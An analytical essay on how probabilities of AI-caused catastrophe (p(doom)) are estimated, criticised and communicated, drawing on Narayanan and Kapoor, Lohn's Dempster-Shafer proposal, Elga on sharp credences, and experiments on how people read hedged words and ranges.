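That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They found speculation instead of quantitative models in the reasons that forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long exercise in 2022 in which AI experts and skilled forecasters tried to change one another's minds. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters' speculation is better informed than anyone else's.

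Judgement can earn trust through a track record. Hickman suggests keeping track of who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, since someone whom AI progress keeps surprising may not be a good judge of whether AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they think success at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future success at predicting milestones. They don't think it carries over to extinction, any more than a good record on elections would make them believe a forecaster about aliens. (They also calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who is accurate except for never going below 1%.)

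Who is right depends on what mainly determines the risk of extinction. If the main question is how fast AI will improve, a good record of forecasting AI progress is relevant. But if it is whether people can control systems far more capable than themselves, no forecaster has a record on that yet.

Shapira doubts that anyone can decline to have a probability. In *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)*, the podcaster Eli Goldfine told him that he didn't see how anyone could form a starting estimate without a reference class. Shapira, whose own figure is 50%, replied that "you could say that about anything". This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that having no reference class means having no opinion, but it doesn't give a listener a reason to prefer 50% to 5%.

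Even when numbers rest on judgement, readers can check them against one another. Hickman imagines a skeptic with a p(doom) of one in a million and a worrier with 10%. The skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their p(doom) to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier would move only to 10.2%, because they already think the attack is 80% likely.

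The skeptic's figures are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom after it is one in 100,000, already ten times the p(doom) the skeptic started with. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the skeptic had said "very unlikely" and then "more worried". The mistake also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that very small probabilities are hard to handle without a lot of quantitative training.

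### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are inflated, and most of their reasons concern the people who make the estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce this belief. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Many forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about human extinction.

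Another of their reasons comes from scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing. They conclude that unsure forecasters should report the higher end of their ranges.

This is only partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.7%, which is well above the middle value of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards the average, and suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". But 3.7 cents is also what this forecaster should pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, so it is odd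 to call 3.7% inflated.

The reasons about who does the estimating are more convincing, but they all suggest overestimation because Narayanan and Kapoor left out the reasons for underestimation. They say they find those less persuasive and outside the scope of the discussion. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives one such reason, which is that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Citing their low figures as a reason not to restrict it would then be circular.

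### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on people who call for restrictions. Unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, a government owes people a reason, because in a liberal democracy it shouldn't limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly. The companies and users who would lose by it can ask why, and they don't have to accept "a forecaster with a good record said 10%" as an explanation. People who call for such rules must therefore justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that the estimates are too high.

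In a preface added in autumn 2026 to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their criticism. They don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and they aren't trying to make safety advocates give up probabilities. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a Forecasting Research Institute project he considers extremely valuable. They want policymakers to understand that a p(doom), unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, doesn't come from a validated model.

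The principle about freedom is attractive, but it covers only one of the parties who might impose something on the public. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, is as skeptical of these forecasts as Narayanan and Kapoor are. She says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the forecasts vary so much "because we are clueless". She also says that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compares AI executives to bankers before the crash of 2008. A company's belief that its next system will be safe is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it. Someone who starts from the public's right not to be endangered will put the burden of proof on the company. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", because each side insists that its own view should stand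 until the other disproves it.

A burden of proof determines what to do while nobody can prove anything, but it doesn't make either outcome more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor go further when they write that restrictions on AI development are not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. The two positions don't outright contradict each other, since a person can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the chance of a crash. But the unreliability of p(doom) doesn't support the claim about restrictions, so Narayanan and Kapoor would need separate evidence about what restrictions do, which in 2024 they promised for a later essay.

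In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for a cruder mistake, which is to say that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* argues that radical uncertainty about safety ought to make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. This point also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, although they don't say that it will be fine.

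Hickman adds that people who reject numbers are forecasting anyway. She says that Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible", which is a slight misreading, since they ask for policies that would help *even if* the risk is negligible. Her better evidence is their advice to reject policies that would make sense if the risk were urgent and serious. A government has to restrict AI development or leave it alone, and either choice implies some view of how likely a catastrophe is or of what the restriction would achieve. That view can be very loose because, as Bradley argued about forced bets, a choice between two options reveals little about what the chooser believes. Policymakers therefore have to judge the risk, but they can do so without having a p(doom).

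Narayanan and Kapoor use a number themselves. When a senior American official called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for them to be comfortable using that label. Their limit is therefore around 0.015%, or one in 6,700. They were defining a word rather than forecasting, so the remark doesn't refute them. But they evidently expected readers to learn something from the comparison, and readers would have learned less from a phrase such as "much too high".

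### Small chances of vast losses

People usually turn a probability into a policy by multiplying it by the size of the loss. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than enough to justify drastic measures. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss almost unlimited, so even a tiny probability makes extinction the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything one might give up. Homeland Security Newswire makes a similar complaint, that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood.

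The comparison works against people who rely on a minute probability and an unlimited loss, but not against someone who believes the chance is 5%. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. Growiec and Prettner also reach their result without an infinite loss. They model a planner who acts for all of humanity and weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The planner accepts the gamble only if the benefit from ever-greater wealth has no upper limit, and would still pay a remarkable amount for safety. But a model of this kind shows what to do about a risk of an assumed size, and can't establish how large the risk actually is.

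In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning, which multiplies a probability by the stakes, for biological risks, and they criticize governments for ignoring it. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. They reject the same reasoning for AI extinction. The difference must lie mainly in the evidence for the probability, so their use of Pascal's wager depends on the complaint that the number has no method behind it. The multiplication makes that complaint more important, since a bad estimate does more damage when someone multiplies it by billions of lives.

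A policymaker also needs to know how far a given policy would change the risk, which no p(doom) reveals. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the policy, *r* the share of that chance the policy would remove, *L* the loss and *C* the cost, the policy is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, and we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The policy breaks even at a *p* of 0.0125%, so even someone at Narayanan and Kapoor's limit for a techno-optimist should support it. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. If the policy would increase the risk, *r* is negative and the policy is a mistake at every value of *p*. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree completely about restrictions.

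Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would qualify. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* supports this approach for a different reason. It argues that extinction is the wrong standard because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. Hickman responds to the phrase "a range of possible estimates" by asking "what range?" A policy worth having if the risk is zero may be far too weak if the risk is 10%.

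## Theory: ways to state uncertainty without a single number

Hickman's question, "what range?", is hard to answer partly because people mean different things by a range. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at "1% to 40%" may mean that she can't settle on a figure between those limits. Or she may mean that the risk is near 1% if powerful AI is easy to control and near 40% if it isn't, which would give researchers a specific question to answer.

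### Why the spread matters

A probability distribution is more informative than a range because it shows how likely each value is, while a range gives only the lowest and highest values. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 19%. Ana thinks nothing anyone could learn would change her estimate much. Ben thinks the risk is 1% if AI is easy to control and 37% if it is hard, and he finds the two equally likely. Both should pay 19 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if catastrophe happens. But Ben would pay a lot for a study that settled how hard control is, which Ana has no use for, because he would then know whether to spend heavily on prevention.

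The health economist Bates applied this idea to real estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone invents advanced AI. The average answer was highest (97%) for there being strong incentives to build and use such systems, and lowest (57%) for a misbehaving AI disempowering nearly everyone. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more.

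Low answers lower a product more than high answers can raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the result stays the same even if the answer on the sixth and last step is 100%.

Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated results, which very small values pull down sharply. He concludes that people in the field overestimate the risk, though he warns against making too much of the 1.6%. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the ordinary average of the products is still about 18.7% when a program draws each step independently, and the fair price of a bet depends on the ordinary average, as the scoring-rule example showed. The simulation does show that an estimate of 18.7% can consist mostly of low-risk cases and a few very high-risk ones. On that basis, Bates sensibly advises funders to plan separately for a high-risk and a low-risk world,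 and to spend more on finding out which one we live in.

His simulated worlds also mix different people's answers. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think a rogue AI will be easy to contain, but the program can pair her answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment, so the result may not match what any respondent believes. Bates admits that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated, and that he had only one model of how the catastrophe would unfold.

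### A probability with a confidence rating

Intelligence agencies often attach a confidence level to a judgement, so an analyst can call something "likely" with "low confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" conflates three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much the analyst expects new information to change the estimate.

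Their example of unreliable evidence is a building at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that it was "of course" part of a weapons program. But his analysts couldn't find the program's other parts, so he could only report this with low confidence. Bush's policy was to strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. If Hayden had said only "95%", Bush wouldn't have learned that the other parts hadn't been found, which was the fact that mattered most to him.

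The search for Osama bin Laden shows the other two. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more information in the autumn of 2010. By the following spring officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and he ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser say the prospect of learning more was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed.

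A safety researcher could report a p(doom) in the same way: "I'd say 10%, based mostly on general arguments; well-informed colleagues say anything from 1% to 50%, and I expect a year of research to move my estimate by a few points." That sentence answers most of the questions a skeptical listener would ask.

People seem able to use such information. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials three scenarios, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building, and varied what analysts said about their confidence in the estimate. When the analysts said more study could change their estimate, the officials' average willingness to wait was a little over 5 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed with one another. When the analysts said more study wouldn't help, the average was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they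 didn't. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways. They gave the same rating three times for only 17% of forecasts, and their ratings differed consistently with the question. Neither experiment involved an unprecedented catastrophe, where people might find it much harder to rate the evidence.

### Should a rational person have a range?

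An imprecise credence covers a range of numbers, as with Smith's bettor, who has separate buying and selling prices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person wouldn't have one. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%, and someone tells you they will offer you two bets, one right after the other.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
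| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both would be foolish, since taking both earns $5 whatever the weather. A person with an exact credence never makes this mistake, because bet A looks good at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%. But if your credence runs from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 to you, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing each bet on its own seems reasonable, so you may end up refusing both.

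Elga considers several responses to this problem. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then the range makes no difference to what you do. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing bet A, but then you would have changed your mind about the weather without learning anything about it. Or you could treat refusing A as a reason to accept B, but Elga objects that B pays the same whether or not you were offered A.

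One reply is that you should look ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, illustrates this with a rule called maximin, under which you choose the option with the best worst-case expected result across your range. If you have refused A, you will refuse B as well, because its worst expected result is −$7.50, which is worse than nothing. If you have accepted A, you will accept B, because a sure $5 beats a worst expected result of −$5. You can foresee both choices, so when someone offers you A you are choosing between $5 and nothing, and you take both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that maximin avoids the double refusal if you are sure that you will stay rational, remember your first choice and keep the same opinion about the weather. He also shows that some more permissive rules fail. Bradley and Steele (2014),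 in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise think Elga assumes too much. Mahtani isn't satisfied with the reply, because she thinks people with imprecise credences bet unpredictably and so can't foresee their own choices.

Maximin also has an awkward consequence for AI policy. A government with a range of 1% to 50% for catastrophe and one with a range of 49% to 50% would both decide whether to buy complete protection as if the risk were 50%. Permissive rules have the opposite fault, since a wide enough range can make every option acceptable. Grilo (2026), who summarized Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Elga and says he is therefore unconcerned by an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

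Elga allows that two perfectly rational people might hold different exact credences on the same evidence, so even if he is right, he hasn't shown that the evidence about AI supports only one figure. His argument is about what to believe and how to bet, so someone with an exact credence of 10% can still tell listeners how little evidence supports it.

### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using it for AI catastrophe. Lohn argues that probability is better suited to randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, than to ignorance, such as not knowing what is carved on its sides. He thinks our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly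 ignorance.

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly have no star |

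The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden sides. If you saw them all, Belief, probability and Plausibility would be the same number.

For AI risk, Lohn suggests a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

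p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Someone who says 25% may mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which has no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. People can also have the same Belief but very different probabilities. Skeptical forecasters put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.001, and concerned forecasters put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both figures could go with a Belief of 0.0005.

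| | Triplet | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 / 0.002 = 0.25 | 0.9985 |

On these numbers, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the forecasters meant this. The forecasters' reasons suggest different levels of Belief, since the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But nobody can recover the triplets from the probabilities, so a 250-fold difference in probability doesn't show whether the groups disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it, or both.

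The formula for p is the weakest part of the proposal. It divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence, so in the concerned group's triplet, the 0.2% that is evidence determines how the other 99.8% is split. Dividing the ignorance evenly would give about 50% instead of 25%. The formula also gives a probability of 100% whenever there is some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, however weak the evidence is.

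### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide how to interpret the remaining 85% and 80%. If the analyst treats them as ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Combining them gives an ignorance of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32. The Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has offered evidence against catastrophe.

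If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The conflict between the experts is (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

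Lohn also tries an intermediate approach, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the figures for and against by 0.3 and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
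| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

(The brief's appendix prints 0.003 for 0.03 in two of its sums, but the totals are right.)

An analyst can therefore combine "15%" and "20%" into a Belief of 3% or 32%. Most of the difference comes from what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, so it is worth asking them.

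Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk have largely read the same arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a root of each figure and multiplies the results, so it works much like an average. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, pooling gives about 17%, which is between the two experts' figures, while Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, well below both.

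Combination rules can produce absurd results too, as Lohn acknowledges. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. A tumor is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule assigns almost all the belief to ignorance, which is more sensible but of little use in treating the patient.

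### What the extra numbers cost

Belief and Plausibility are also guesses. Lohn describes them, like probabilities, as attempts to quantify the unknowable, and thinks policymakers should be just as skeptical of them. An expert who can't justify 10% may be no better at justifying [0.02, 0.18, 0.8]. Forecasters' Beliefs may also be less accurate than their probabilities, because they have had far more practice with probabilities. Lohn sees some chance that Beliefs would be more accurate, because it can be easier to judge how reliable a witness is than whether the witness is right. Accuracy would be hard to check, since a Belief of 0.03 with a Plausibility of 0.32 is consistent with the event happening or not happening.

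A decision may also need a single number. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. A policymaker with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% still doesn't know whether to adopt it, and using a rule to choose a figure in between means going back to a point estimate. If the threshold is 0.0125%, as in the earlier example, the measure is worthwhile across the whole range, so the policymaker doesn't need a single number.

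Lohn's actual recommendation avoids most of these problems. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer both questions without a combination rule.

Lohn also sees it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but their everyday meanings could easily mislead people. Plausibility rises as ignorance grows, and he expects some alarmingly high values may lead to more aggressive policy. A newspaper could truthfully report that the concerned group in his example finds catastrophe "99.85% plausible", and most readers would take that to mean it is almost certain.

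## Experiments: how people read numbers and hedged words

Experiments can show how readers would take "99.85% plausible", and psychologists have tested many similar wordings. American intelligence analysts came across the problem earlier, by accident.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a CIA estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. The lowest answer, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, was 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

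Kent asked only a few colleagues, after the fact, so we can't tell from his figures how common such gaps are. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Hedged words can mislead readers when the stakes are high. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were good. The general who wrote the report said he had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

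Kent wanted to give a few words fixed meanings, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", preferred phrases like "may well", which writers can use to hint at odds when they lack the evidence for "probably". Kent regarded this as fudging. Academics hint at odds in the same way when they write that AI "may well" cause a catastrophe.

### Putting a number beside the word

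The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines its likelihood words as ranges of probability, so researchers can check whether readers understand them as intended. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes an experiment that he and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with its table of definitions. The other saw the range next to each likelihood word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

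| Term | What the IPCC means | Answers in that range, word only | Answers in that range, word and number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the number roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. It also made answers more similar across languages, which matters because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did.

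But people still got about 60% of answers wrong when they had the range in front of them. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people's own views of the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. A skeptic's views on AI risk could easily influence how they interpret a safety researcher's "10%" in the same way.

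Budescu also thinks the IPCC's ranges are too extreme. When he and other researchers redrew them to fit how Americans use the words in daily life, about 40% of Australian and British answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own.

Some cautious words, but not others, therefore seem to make a danger sound smaller, as people who state probabilities fear. Readers will probably infer too low a figure when a scientist calls an AI catastrophe "very likely", and too high a figure when the scientist calls it "very unlikely" and means 2%.

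When several experts give forecasts, listeners tend to average numerical ones but add up verbal ones, according to a summary of Mislavsky (2019), *Combining probability forecasts*. A listener might stay near 60% after two experts say "60%", but conclude "very likely" after two say "likely". Becoming more confident makes sense only if the experts have separate evidence, and people who study AI risk mostly don't. If the pattern holds for AI, a listener who hears ten of them call catastrophe "a real possibility" could end up more worried than any of the ten.

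### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom (1,484,000). Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the figure and the report's writers on seven-point scales.

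| Average rating | Figure only | Figure and range | Figure and words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The verbal statement lowered trust in the source by 0.21, and the range hardly lowered it at all. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for ranges in a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

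The comparison puts words at a slight disadvantage, because "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't specify by how much. Readers have good reason to trust a figure less when it could be wrong by an unknown amount. Surprisingly, though, halving or doubling the range in the second experiment made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. If that is also true of AI risk, "10%, but anywhere from 1% to 50%" may sound almost as certain as "10%, give or take 2 points".

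Some qualifiers had no detectable effect. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" didn't find the figure more uncertain than people who read "116,000", and adding "around" to a figure in an article about migration made no detectable difference either. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested three versions of a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Giving the unemployment rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made it seem slightly more uncertain but didn't significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only "estimated" made no significant difference.

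In the migration experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure less, but they responded to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for anyone discussing AI risk with a divided audience.

The figures in these experiments were all statistics about the present, produced by a known method, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast, usually made without such a method. The experiments also compared ways to qualify a number, but an academic who hedges about AI often gives no number at all. The experiments therefore support adding a range to a p(doom) more than they support stating a p(doom) in the first place.

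### Confident speakers and uncertain forecasts

An advisor can sound sure of herself and still give an uncertain forecast. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that varied the advisor's confidence separately from the uncertainty of the forecast. In many of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice they received was always good because it was based on betting odds.

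In experiments, people thought less of advisors who began with "I am not sure, but", though not of those who gave a probability. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who produces population projections, quotes the results. Participants rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win. When they had to choose, more than 80% chose an advisor who gave an approximate chance over one who gave a flat prediction. The blogger, who had thought that planners wanted certainty, suggests that people may not find 100% certainty credible.

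The exception was "The Cubs will probably win," which people rated below the flat prediction, even though a 57% chance also means that the Cubs will probably win. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advisors who put confidence intervals around numerical forecasts. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to use the advisor's forecast instead of their own when it included an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

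On this evidence, a safety researcher who firmly says "10%" will make a better impression than an academic who says "I'm not sure, but it's probably fine", even if they know equally little. That is a reason to be careful with the number. Sports fans can reasonably assume that a 57% chance is based on a long record of games and bets, but there is no such record to justify trusting a p(doom) as much.

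Participants also preferred advice with a probability of 73% or 85% to advice close to 50%, INSEAD Knowledge reported. This preference is partly sensible, because a forecast near 50% doesn't help much with picking a winner. But people may also take high confidence as a sign of expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found the reverse among reflective thinkers, who saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones unless the situation itself was very certain. An extreme p(doom) might therefore impress some audiences and put off others.

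There is less evidence on whether people read exact figures as a sign of confidence. In a talk reviewing earlier research, Rude (2023) said that overly precise predictions may make experts more credible, while ranges may not make them less credible. By that logic, Robins's 2.76% could sound more expert than "about 3%", though none of those studies involved forecasts of extinction.

Grammar may also matter. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) states its finding in its title. Gaertig and Simmons saw something similar with numbers, since "There is a 57% chance" did better than a flat prediction but "I am 57% confident" only matched it. "My p(doom) is 10%" is more honest than "the chance of doom is 10%" because it makes clear that the figure is one person's opinion, but it is also less persuasive if these results carry over to AI risk.

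### What rounding costs

How much information a number contains is a separate question from how listeners perceive it. If forecasters can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, replacing both with "likely" loses nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters can make such distinctions, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

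They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Then they rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a wider category and graded it again. With two categories, for example, every forecast below 50% becomes 25%. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

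| Forecasters | Seven categories (official intelligence terms) | Three categories | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look very large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The median loss for superforecasters with two categories was still large, at 142%.

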